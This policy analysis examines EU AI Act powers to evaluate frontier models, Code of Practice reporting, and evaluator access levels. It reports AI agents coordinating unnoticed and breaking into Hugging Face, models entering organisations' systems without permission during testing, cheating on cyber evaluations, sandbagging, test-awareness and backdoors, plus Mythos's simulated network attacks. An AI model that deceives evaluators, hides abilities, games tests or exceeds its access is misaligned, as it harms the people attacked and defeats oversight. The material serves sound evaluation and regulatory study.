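The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), an earlier set of answers to common questions, cites recital 97 and adds a third condition for the exemption, that the model must not be one with systemic risk. On that reading, no frontier developer could use the exemption. The Commission did not repeat the condition in its 2025 list of ways to place a model on the market, so companies can question how firmly it holds this position. Even without the exemption, the Commission would still have to show that the company had placed the model on the EU market before the Act applied.

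Pistillo argues that a model used inside a company can count as placed on the market. Companies rarely use a bare model internally. They connect it to tools, data and permissions, which makes it part of an AI system. Under the AI Act, putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", so a developer does this when it gives the system to staff in an EU office. Recital 97 then treats the model inside the system as placed on the market. Pistillo also considers a broader reading, in which any use of a model in the company's own business counts as placing it on the market, but concedes that this would erase most of the difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service", which the Act defines separately.

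The main objection comes from Article 2, which sets the Act's scope. It covers companies that put *systems* into service, but mentions *models* only when a company places them on the market. A recital can help to interpret an article but can't override it, so a court might refuse to use recital 97 to extend the Act to models that a company hasn't placed on the market. Article 2 also has two research exceptions. Pistillo reads Article 2(6) as exempting models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, and Article 2(8) as exempting research and testing before internal use begins. A model that employees use every day would be covered unless its sole purpose was scientific. Companies that use AI to build their next commercial model would probably dispute how much of that work counts as scientific research.

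These exceptions matter for the Hugging Face case because OpenAI was still testing the models. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), argues that the Act has a structural gap because lawmakers wrote it for finished, marketed models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) considers the incident reportable under the Act but warns that future ones may not be. California avoided the problem with Senate Bill 53, which explicitly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

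The Commission could also reach an internal model that is closely related to one on sale. Under its guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the main round of training that builds its general abilities, and includes everything the provider later does to the model, before or after release. An internal research version could therefore count as the same model as a commercial product if both came from the same run. This interpretation would also help the Commission to demand a version without safeguards, because the company could not easily call it a separate model that it had never sold. It would not help with a model from a new pre-training run if the company had kept everything from that run to itself.

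*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Both companies sell models in Europe, so the Commission could question them without deciding whether the Act covers their internal models.

### Models withheld from Europe

The European Commission's position is weakest when a developer sells a model elsewhere but keeps it out of the EU. The Commission expects a developer that wants to stay outside the Act to exclude distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other companies' products. Weil advises American developers to write this exclusion into their contracts.

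If a customer breaches the contract by selling a product containing the model in Europe, the customer counts as the model's provider under the guidelines. The Commission could then demand access to the model from a company that can use it only through an API and has no weights to hand over.

The Act also applies to some foreign AI systems whose output people use in the EU. An American consultancy that ran a withheld model and sent the results to a client in Paris might come under that rule. But the rule covers systems, not the models that Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate. Hackers in another country could also use a withheld model against a European hospital, but the harm alone would not give the Commission a right to test the model.

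### What providers owe before release

The Act gives the AI Office some warning of new frontier models. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks begin then, possibly months before there is a finished model to test.

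Providers submit a short notification that gives the estimated computation to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains the method. The estimate may be off by up to 30 percent. Providers must count computation spent on generating private training data, even data they later discard. They need not count the computation used to train a "parent" model that they distill, which means training a smaller model on its outputs. A distilled model could therefore be highly capable without triggering a notification, leaving the Commission to designate it as carrying systemic risk.

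A provider may argue in its notification that the model does not belong in the systemic-risk category. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument, and the Commission will not accept planned safeguards as a reason for exemption. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can place the model in the category on its own initiative and fine the provider.

| Step before release | When | What the AI Office gets |
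|---|---|---|
| Notification of a systemic-risk model | Within two weeks of knowing that it will reach the threshold | A document |
| Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | From the start of the large pre-training run | Neither documents nor access automatically |
| Appointment of an EU representative, for providers based abroad | Before the model enters the EU market | A contact, but no access |
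| Informal cooperation during training | Whenever the company agrees | Whatever the company chooses to share |

None of these steps gives the AI Office a right to use the model. The European Commission seems to believe it can demand access before release, since it warns companies outside the Code of Practice that they may face more access requests "throughout the entire model lifecycle". A developer could answer that it isn't yet the model's provider, and that the research exclusion covers a model still in training.

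The same objection would undermine the notification duty, which would make little sense if it applied only after release. The Commission avoids this result by applying the duty to companies that train a model "with a view to" placing it on the market. A company that plans to keep a model in-house could then say it has nothing to notify. If it later decided to release the model, the AI Office would have lost most of its advance warning.

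### Older models, new versions and open weights

Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's broad concept of a model helps companies because the 2027 deadline also covers updated versions of those models. If a company released a model in May 2025 and sold an improved version in October 2026 without a new pre-training run, both count as one model under the guidelines. A new pre-training run creates a new model, whatever the company calls it.

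It is unclear whether the Commission can demand access to one of these older models before August 2027. There would be little compliance to check before then, but the Commission could also seek access to investigate systemic risk, a ground that does not depend on a breach. A provider might argue that giving access is itself one of the duties postponed to 2027. The question will matter less as newer models replace the old ones.

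The same approach to versions would help the Commission deal with frequent model updates. ENISA's agreement left out Mythos 5.1. If that model came from the same pre-training run as Mythos 5, the Commission could argue that a single access decision covered both.

The guidelines set a different test for anyone who modifies another provider's model. The modifier normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 2 × 10^25 operations, more than most modifiers could afford. Someone who strips out the safeguards with a small amount of further training would use far less, and so would not normally become a provider, even though the change could make the model much more dangerous.

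Open-weight models largely remove the problem of access because anyone can download their weights. The AI Office can run one on its own computers without an access decision or the developer's knowledge, and can retrain it to see what it can do without its safeguards. The Office still needs enough computing power, and it can learn little from the weights about the training data or the developer's own tests.

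Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from keeping technical documentation for the authorities only if the model carries no systemic risk. The Commission can therefore still demand documents for the most capable open-weight models. The licence must also let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without payment. A licence that bans commercial use, or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users, does not qualify.

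### Companies based abroad

A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a model on the market, unless the open-source exemption applies. This gives the European Commission a contact within its jurisdiction. Under the Commission's text of Article 92, the provider or its representative must supply the information requested, but people authorised to act for the company must provide the access. The representative can pass on a decision but probably can't open servers outside the EU to the Commission.

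If the company refuses, the Commission's influence depends on what the company has in Europe. A fine is easier to collect from a business with European subsidiaries, bank accounts and customers. Collecting from a company without them could be hard, because American courts have traditionally declined to enforce foreign penalties. A developer that publishes weights from abroad and earns nothing in the EU has little to lose, although the AI Office can at least test the published model without the developer's help.

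### Whether demands for access keep models out of Europe

Pressing for access could backfire, because a developer can escape the model rules by staying out of the EU. A company that fears losing control of its weights, or a long dispute over safeguards, might launch its newest model everywhere except Europe. The Commission would then lose its legal claim to test the model, and European companies would lose a tool that their competitors and attackers might have. Help Net Security expected the new powers to worsen already tense relations with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In Soares's report, Touzet urged regulators to focus on the few providers with the most capable models, which are also the companies that could withhold the most advanced models.

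The usual reply is that the European market is too large to give up. A hypothetical company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, a fifth of it from the EU, would face a maximum fine of €600 million, or about eight weeks of its European sales. Leaving Europe to avoid a fine would make no commercial sense, especially if a rival stayed and took the customers.

The reply is much weaker when the company withholds a single model for a few months. The company can keep selling its older models in Europe, so it loses only the extra revenue from the new one, and it avoids an early test of the model regulators most want to see. Mythos Preview is not evidence that this has happened, because Anthropic restricted it everywhere and gave the risk of misuse as its reason. If regulators first asked only for API access, companies would be less tempted to withhold a model.

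## What companies and their outside evaluators report to the AI Office

Companies that sell frontier models in Europe send the AI Office a lot of information even if it never investigates them. Most of the reporting rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice that covers models with systemic risk. The Commission offers companies that sign the Code more predictability and less paperwork, and it focuses its enforcement on whether they follow it. The Code will serve until formal European standards for these models are ready, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

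### What signatories file, and who reads it

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a general plan for all its frontier models. The company divides each risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far, so the AI Office can see early what the company expects.

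The Framework must also show who in the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) separates four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, monitoring it, and giving assurance that the arrangement works. To be presumed compliant, a large company must give the monitoring job to an executive who does not also run research or product development. The AI Office can use the Framework to check that these roles are separate.

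In the Model Report, the company has to justify its conclusion that a particular model's risks are acceptable and name the conditions under which that conclusion would no longer hold. The company must include all evaluation results relevant to the risks, explain how it brought out the model's abilities, and attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It also outlines its plans for developing the model over the next six months.

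| Document | When the AI Office receives it |
|---|---|
| Framework | Within five business days of the company's final approval, which must come at least two weeks before release |
| Model Report | By the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the company sends an interim report |
| Updated Model Report | Normally every six months for the company's most capable models, and whenever something seriously weakens the case that the risks are acceptable |
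| First report of a serious incident | Within 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm |
| Later incident reports | At least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, with a final report within 60 days after that |

The Code does not require the AI Office to approve any of these documents before a release. If the office accepts that a company is acting in good faith, the company may launch a model with only an interim report, which must give the reasons for going ahead but need not include the test results. Customers could then use the model for three weeks before the office sees those results.

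The deadlines for reporting an incident run from the moment a company learns that its model was involved. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the Act. But no deadline would have run during the months when OpenAI's agents coordinated unnoticed. A near miss does not need its own incident report, though the company must consider whether the near miss undermines the Model Report.

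The AI Office sees Frameworks in full, and sees Model Reports in full unless a national security law requires the company to remove something. National authorities receive reports of incidents that fall within their legal remit. The public gets much less, because signatories must publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can leave out sensitive commercial information. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticised this rule for limiting public scrutiny. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long "system cards" about new models anyway, but they choose what to include.

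### When outsiders must test a model

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to supplement their own tests before release with tests by qualified independent evaluators. There are two exemptions.

A company does not need outside evaluators if its new model is about as safe as one it already knows well. That older model must have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 or have passed the Code's full risk assessment. The new model must score no higher on tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk, and the company must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. A model that advances the frontier can hardly meet these conditions, but a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model often will. One weakness of the rule is that a model from before July 2025 can be used for the comparison even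 if no outsider ever tested it.

A company is also exempt if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, and explain in the Model Report why no outside evaluator took part. A company can discourage applicants by offering low fees or awkward terms, which makes this exemption hard to police.

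Appendix 3.4 sets out what evaluators should receive:

- "adequate access" to the model, which can include its internal workings and a version with few safeguards
- information such as the instructions built into the model, relevant training data and earlier test results
- enough time, with at least 20 business days "appropriate for most" risks and methods
- enough computing power, staff and engineering help to find faults that would lower the model's score

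The company may not store or analyse outside testers' prompts or the model's answers without the testers' permission. The Code is much less definite about how much access testers get. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that it does not specify what appropriate access means in practice.

After releasing a model, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of findings by no more than 30 business days.

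The AI Office learns what pre-release evaluators found mainly from the company, which attaches any available evaluator reports to its Model Report as far as confidentiality agreements allow. A company can also arrange for evaluators to tell the office directly what access and resources they had. But the Code binds only the companies that sign it, so it doesn't require evaluators to warn the office when a company ignores their findings.

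### Who counts as qualified and independent

The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. This leaves open whether an evaluator that gets part of its income from the company's fees counts as dependent. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited specialists to help the AI Office work out more precise requirements. The office chose 20 organisations, and experts from 19 of them attended an online workshop on 15 July.

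The European Commission published the outcome on 21 October in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The AI Office proposes to score evaluators on their knowledge of the risk in question, their skill at running evaluations, and their freedom from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The participants gave positive feedback but also raised concerns, and suggested clarifying the scoring system, including the criteria for financial and management independence. The office describes its views as open to change and may disclose only parts of the system, so a company can't yet be sure that the evaluator it hires will satisfy the regulator.

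A score suits the problem because dependence is a matter of degree. An evaluator that earns 5 percent of its income from a company can afford to lose the contract, while one that earns 60 percent may not survive without it. Evaluators can also depend on companies for access, so even an unpaid one may hesitate to publish a harsh report if it hopes to see the next model early. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship as lopsided, with no uniform set of rules for evaluators to rely on.

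If the AI Office rejected every evaluator with past contracts in the industry, more companies could truthfully say they had found nobody qualified and release their models without outside testing. The office would do better to accept some financial ties, provided the Model Report discloses them, and to be strict about who controls the evaluators' conclusions.

### From a planned test to a Model Report

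Much depends on the company's own choices. In a hypothetical case, a signatory about to release a model wants to know how well it can break into computer networks. The company's Framework places a model in the dangerous tier if it succeeds in at least 50 percent of simulated break-in attempts. The company has also chosen a safety margin of five percentage points, so it will treat any result of 45 percent or more as unacceptable without further safeguards.

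The company selects ten exercises, decides which tools the model may use, and runs each exercise 20 times. The model succeeds in 84 of the 200 attempts, or 42 percent. An outside evaluator then spends four weeks on the same exercises with better tools and reaches 47 percent. The company can release the model as it is based on its own result, but would need to add safeguards based on the evaluator's. Both results would have passed if the margin were two points instead of five.

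The AI Office can check much of this from documents. The Framework includes the threshold, and its record of changes would show whether the company had raised the threshold shortly before release. In the Model Report, the company must justify the margin, describe the tools, and explain whether and how the evaluator's input affected its decision. The office can also ask for a detailed description of the evaluations and a record of the key decisions.

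The raw samples can fail to reveal an error that changes the result. Suppose a faulty tool ruined 20 of the company's 200 attempts, and the model would otherwise have succeeded in all 20. The true score would then be 104 out of 200, or 52 percent, above the threshold. If the company attached only the minimum of five random samples, there would be a 59 percent chance that none came from a ruined attempt. With 50 samples, the chance would be well under 1 percent. The Code lets the office ask for a sufficiently large number of further samples, and the office should do so routinely for any result close to a threshold.

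Even so, no document can show whether another week of work would have raised the score to 60 percent.

### How much outside testing companies report

Late in 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' practices with the Code's rules on outside evaluation, using the developers' publications and survey answers. The results for the five American companies were uneven.

| Company and model | Outside evaluators named | Most extensive access reported | Longest continuous access | Publication by evaluators |
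|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Early versions of the model | Not given | After company review, with possible redactions |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine, including METR and UK AISI | Version without safety training or filters | Two to three weeks | Free for tests of the released model; company approval for earlier tests |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | Filters switched off | Three to five weeks | Google's staff wrote the reports |
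| xAI, Grok 4 | None | Version without safety training or filters | More than five weeks | After company review, with possible redactions |
| Meta, Llama 4 | No outside testing mentioned | Not given | Not given | Not given |

OpenAI named the most evaluators, but even its longest period of access was shorter than the 20 business days that the Code describes as appropriate for most tests. Google paid its evaluators and let them choose their methods, then had its own experts rate the severity of the findings. Outsiders can't judge whether anonymous testers were independent, though the AI Office could ask for their names. Among the three Chinese developers, Z.ai reported using a government-linked evaluator and allowing unlimited queries, while the institute found no mention of outside testing of DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models.

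The survey answers are self-reported. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Llama 4 came out before the Act's duties began in August 2025, so the table provides a baseline but little evidence of how companies behave now that the Commission can fine them. Even the versions without safeguards were available only through an API, which fits the Future of Life Institute's (2026) observation that outside evaluators rarely get to examine a model's internals.

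Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must give the AI Office the same Frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports as the other three, but must show in another way that it meets the Act's rules on copyright and transparency. Signing only the safety chapter makes little difference to what the AI Office learns about dangerous capabilities.

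Meta has refused to sign the Code of Practice. The AI Act's duties still apply to it, but it has not promised to send the AI Office a Model Report with each release or to meet the Code's deadlines. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that companies that have not signed compare their own measures with the Code and explain any gaps. Apart from that, the AI Office depends on Meta's notification of a new model, incident reports, complaints from other businesses, and any information the Office requests.

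It is also debatable whether a non-signatory must use outside evaluators. The European Commission bases the requirement on Article 55(1)(b), which tells providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not mention outsiders, so Meta could argue that thorough internal testing is enough. The Commission has begun to press its view anyway. Virkkunen said in October that the safety questions it sent in August had gone to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She said the questions came with guidance on how to conduct an outside evaluation. That guidance has therefore probably reached some companies that never signed the Code.

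### Who decides what is safe

The Code leaves the most important decision, how much risk is acceptable, to the company. CSET sees the duty to define the acceptable level in advance as a safeguard, because a company can't then relax its standard to suit a launch. But a company may still revise its Framework if it records and explains the change and sends the new version to the AI Office, which weakens the safeguard. It could do so a few weeks before a release, leaving the office little time to object.

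Some companies' frameworks contain "marginal risk" clauses, which allow a riskier model if competitors have already released something comparable. At a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026, the AI Office said that such clauses could apply only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, according to the German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. The office had not yet settled how a company should prove that a rival's model was as dangerous as its own.

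Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that companies make judgements throughout testing and present them as technical facts. They decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for dangerous abilities, it counted the model's refusals as successes. This was cautious, since a model that refuses may well be able to do the task, but it was still a choice to risk overestimating the model's abilities rather than underestimating them. OpenAI also reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's alignment, meaning its trained disposition to behave as intended, and more testing would not have settled whether that was acceptable.

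Each company now largely decides which of its choices to report. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life at which companies have to make such judgements. The AI Office would own and maintain it, and the next revision of the Code would require each provider to record its decision at every point and the principles behind it. The office would not prescribe the decisions, but it could compare them. If four companies counted refusals as successes and a fifth counted them as failures, the office could ask the fifth to explain why.

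The proposal would take fewer resources than testing models, and the office could start with documents that are already public. The danger is boilerplate, because lawyers can write a plausible principle to fit any decision after the fact, and an entry in a public list might make a bad choice look respectable. A taxonomy would also miss judgements that nobody has yet recognised as judgements. It would be most useful for choosing which tests the office should repeat, starting with the companies whose answers differ most from everyone else's.

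There is still a good case for starting with the companies' evidence, because they can report on every release, whereas the AI Office could examine only a few in depth. Several of the office's officials, writing with independent experts, have argued that evaluations should yield meaningful information without burdening developers excessively, according to MLex's *AI evaluations should avoid excessive burdens, EU officials say in joint article*. The regulator can also check the different kinds of report against one another. Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage*, describes a sequence in which evaluations produce claims about risk, documentation lets others examine those claims, and incident reports reveal where they were wrong. If a company reports that its model can't break out of a test environment and the model then does so, the regulator learns about both the model's abilities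 and the reliability of the company's testing.

The incidents of summer 2026 tested this approach. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed in late July that three of its models had entered three organisations' systems without permission during testing, as Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews's reporting from mid-October.

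## What each level of access allows an evaluator to find

Testing a model can answer some questions that a company's documents leave open, and the evaluator's level of access determines which ones. Someone typing questions into a public chatbot learns far less than someone who can retrain the model or read the company's logs. The difference matters most for dangerous abilities that a model shows only occasionally.

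### Public access and rare successes

Anyone can test a model that is on sale. An evaluator with an ordinary account can find out what an ordinary customer can get from the model, including whether its safeguards stop a plainly worded request for help with a crime. The public interface is the right place to test this because it is what customers use.

Public access is poorly suited to finding the limits of what a model can do. Safeguards interfere with testing, and Charnock and colleagues point out that caps on the number of requests can stop an evaluator from collecting enough results to be statistically meaningful. Public access also comes too late to affect the decision to release the model.

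Simple arithmetic shows why the number of attempts matters. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2 percent of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The probability that *n* attempts all fail is:

0.98^*n*

If a model succeeds at a task in 2 percent of independent attempts, an evaluator limited to 50 attempts has a 36 percent chance of seeing only failures, and might then wrongly report that the model lacks the ability. With 500 attempts, that chance falls to about 0.004 percent. An evaluator whose interface allows more requests can therefore find an ability they might miss through the public interface, even if the model and its safeguards are identical.

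If the safeguards block nine attempts in ten, the success rate falls from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, and the evaluator needs about ten times as many attempts.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance that 50 attempts all fail | Chance that 500 attempts all fail | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (no safeguards) | 36% | 0.004% | 149 |
| 0.2% (safeguards on) | 90% | 37% | 1,497 |

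An evaluator who has seen a model fail 50 times without a success can still put an upper bound on its success rate. The usual 95 percent bound is the success rate at which 50 straight failures would happen only 5 percent of the time, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8 percent. The model could therefore still succeed about once in 17 tries, which would be enough for a criminal who can automate the attempts. After 500 straight failures, the bound drops to 0.6 percent.

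All of this assumes that the attempts are independent. If the evaluator forgot to install a program that the task requires, all 500 attempts will fail for that reason, the bound will be meaningless, and running more attempts won't help.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) recommends testing without safeguards when the aim is to find the most harm a model could do. A company can switch off its filters, which are separate programs that screen prompts and answers, or supply a "helpful-only" version of the model, which it has not trained to refuse harmful requests. If the company only switches off the filters, the model may still refuse, and an evaluator can mistake a refusal for inability. An evaluator who also wants to know how well the safeguards work needs to test the released version too.

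### UK AISI's test of Mythos Preview

UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and learned a good deal from the model's actions alone. The institute began with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden data. Mythos succeeded in 73 percent of attempts at expert level, where no model had completed any exercise before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

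These exercises test skills one at a time, whereas a real attacker has to combine them. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network in 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. The testers gave the model access to the network, told it to attack, and allowed it ten attempts. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, which are the short chunks of text, often words or parts of words, that a model reads or writes.

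Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of the ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an attack on an industrial control system. AISI warned that this doesn't show the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the exercise.

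The simulated networks had no defenders and little of the defensive software that real companies use, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. The model's performance was still improving as it approached the 100-million-token limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

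A few weeks later Anthropic supplied a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that it completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With so few attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent for three successes in ten and from 26 to 88 percent for six in ten, so the scores on The Last Ones do not prove that the newer version was better. Its completion of Cooling Tower, which no model had managed before, is stronger evidence. For a regulator, this means a test result can go out of date while the model's name stays the same.

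### How hard the evaluator tries

These results depended heavily on the computing budget. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026). An evaluator who stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens would have recorded no completions, even with full access to Mythos.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how general this effect is. The researchers tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine, cybersecurity and expert knowledge, mostly with budgets ten to a thousand times larger than usual. When a model's working memory filled up, it could replace earlier material with a summary. It could also submit answers repeatedly, and in some runs it was told each time whether the answer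 was correct. The researchers deliberately kept these methods simple, so a determined attacker could probably get more out of the same models.

Larger computing budgets helped substantially in cybersecurity and mathematics, and newer models generally gained the most. On a set of medical questions, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written.

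AISI also measured how the token budget affects a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete 80 percent of the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. For the most advanced models, the estimated horizon on AISI's cybersecurity exercises rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million. A regulator shown only the lower figure could seriously underestimate which attacks the models could carry out.

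Long tests can be inexpensive. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint project with the security company Irregular, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the average price, 500 attempts at one task would cost about $5,000, and the total grows with the number of tasks. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same absolute amount, so each further gain cost twice as much as the last. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

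Elicitation has no natural end point, because a better prompt or tool may always exist. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests matching the effort a motivated criminal would make, but doesn't specify how much that is. AISI is trying to define a minimum budget by checking whether a model's performance has stopped improving. Until there is an agreed standard, evaluators should report scores at several budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend, so that readers can see whether scores were still rising when the test ended.

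The Code of Practice requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, suited to the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. The Future of Life Institute checked eight companies' 2025 models against this rule and found relevant methods in the reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

### Reasoning, probabilities and further training

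Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. An evaluator who can read this "chain of thought" is more likely to learn whether a model failed because it lacked the skill, refused the task or underperformed on purpose. The reasoning can also reveal false successes, such as a score earned by cheating. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cybersecurity evaluations. However, the written reasoning may leave out whatever actually determined the answer.

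Output probabilities give the evaluator more information from each question. Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a multiple-choice question tests knowledge of a dangerous procedure, and the model gives the correct letter a probability of 3 percent. An evaluator with access to the probabilities can read that figure from a single query, while one without access might ask the question 100 times and get the correct letter anywhere from zero to six times. The advantage shrinks in long tasks such as a network attack, because too many different sequences of actions could lead to success. Companies have a reason to withhold the probabilities, since outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's size and design.

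Fine-tuning, or training the model further on the evaluator's own examples, shows what a model could do if someone modified it. It is especially useful for models with published weights and those that customers can fine-tune through an API. It can also bring out abilities that a model conceals. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that tests of outputs missed concealed abilities, while methods using the models' internals did better but raised false alarms. Brief further training restored full performance, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't concealing anything. A higher score after fine-tuning is therefore good evidence of what someone could make the model do, but weak evidence that the model was hiding anything.

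### Inside the model

An evaluator with deeper access can read a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. A common tool is a probe, a small program trained to recognise a pattern in those numbers. Researchers have used probes to study whether models can distinguish tests from ordinary use, which matters because a model that can do so might behave better when tested.

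*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) compared probes of 11 models' activations with the models' own answers about whether they were in a test. For one small model, the probe scored 0.873 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the model's answers were right only 51 percent of the time, which is close to chance. An evaluator who relied on those answers would have missed information that was present in the activations. Not every model showed this gap, and another small model answered correctly 77 percent of the time. A strong probe result also does not prove that a model acts differently when it recognises a test.

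With full access to the weights, an evaluator can also calculate gradients, which measure how a small change in the input or inside the model would alter the output. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) describe in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* how gradients can help find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave when it meets a particular phrase. An evaluator who could only ask the model questions would have to find the phrase by chance.

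*AuditBench* (2026) gave an AI investigator different sets of tools and measured how often it identified habits that researchers had trained into other models. The most successful were black-box tools that organised the questioning. Tools for reading activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent for one group of models but made almost no difference for another. However, some of the habits, such as flattery and self-promotion, showed up in ordinary conversation, so the comparison favoured the black-box tools that evaluators have now. A backdoor that doesn't affect a model's behaviour until it is triggered would be a fairer test of whether deeper access helps.

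Most of the evidence that examining a model's internals is useful comes from models with published weights. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried full white-box access on a closed commercial model. A regulator that demanded such access today would need specialists who could use it, and even they might learn less from it than from another month of testing the model with well-designed prompts.

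### Training records, logs and staff

Even a complete copy of the weights reveals little about how the company built the model or what the model has done since. Training records help show how it was built. If they show that the company removed most texts on virology from the training data, for example, an evaluator might check whether the model could gain that knowledge through fine-tuning or a search tool.

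Deployment logs record what people asked a model to do and what it did, including the tools it used. An evaluator would naturally look there for something like the months of unnoticed coordination among OpenAI's agents. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a framework for investigating incidents, notes that an outside regulator typically starts with only inputs, outputs and visible behaviour, and depends on the company for the rest. It uses "grey-box" to mean access to logs and settings without the model's internals, whereas Charnock and colleagues use it to mean limited access to the internals. Because the meaning varies, a regulator would do better to list the items it wants than to ask for "grey-box access".

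Interviews with staff can reveal whether a company follows its own rules. In Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), access of this kind marks the difference between testing a model and auditing a company. They propose four levels of assurance, with very rough costs:

| Level | Typical scale | What an auditor can detect | What an auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
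| 1 | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Several months; $1 million or more | Selective reporting of test results; gaps between policy and practice | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
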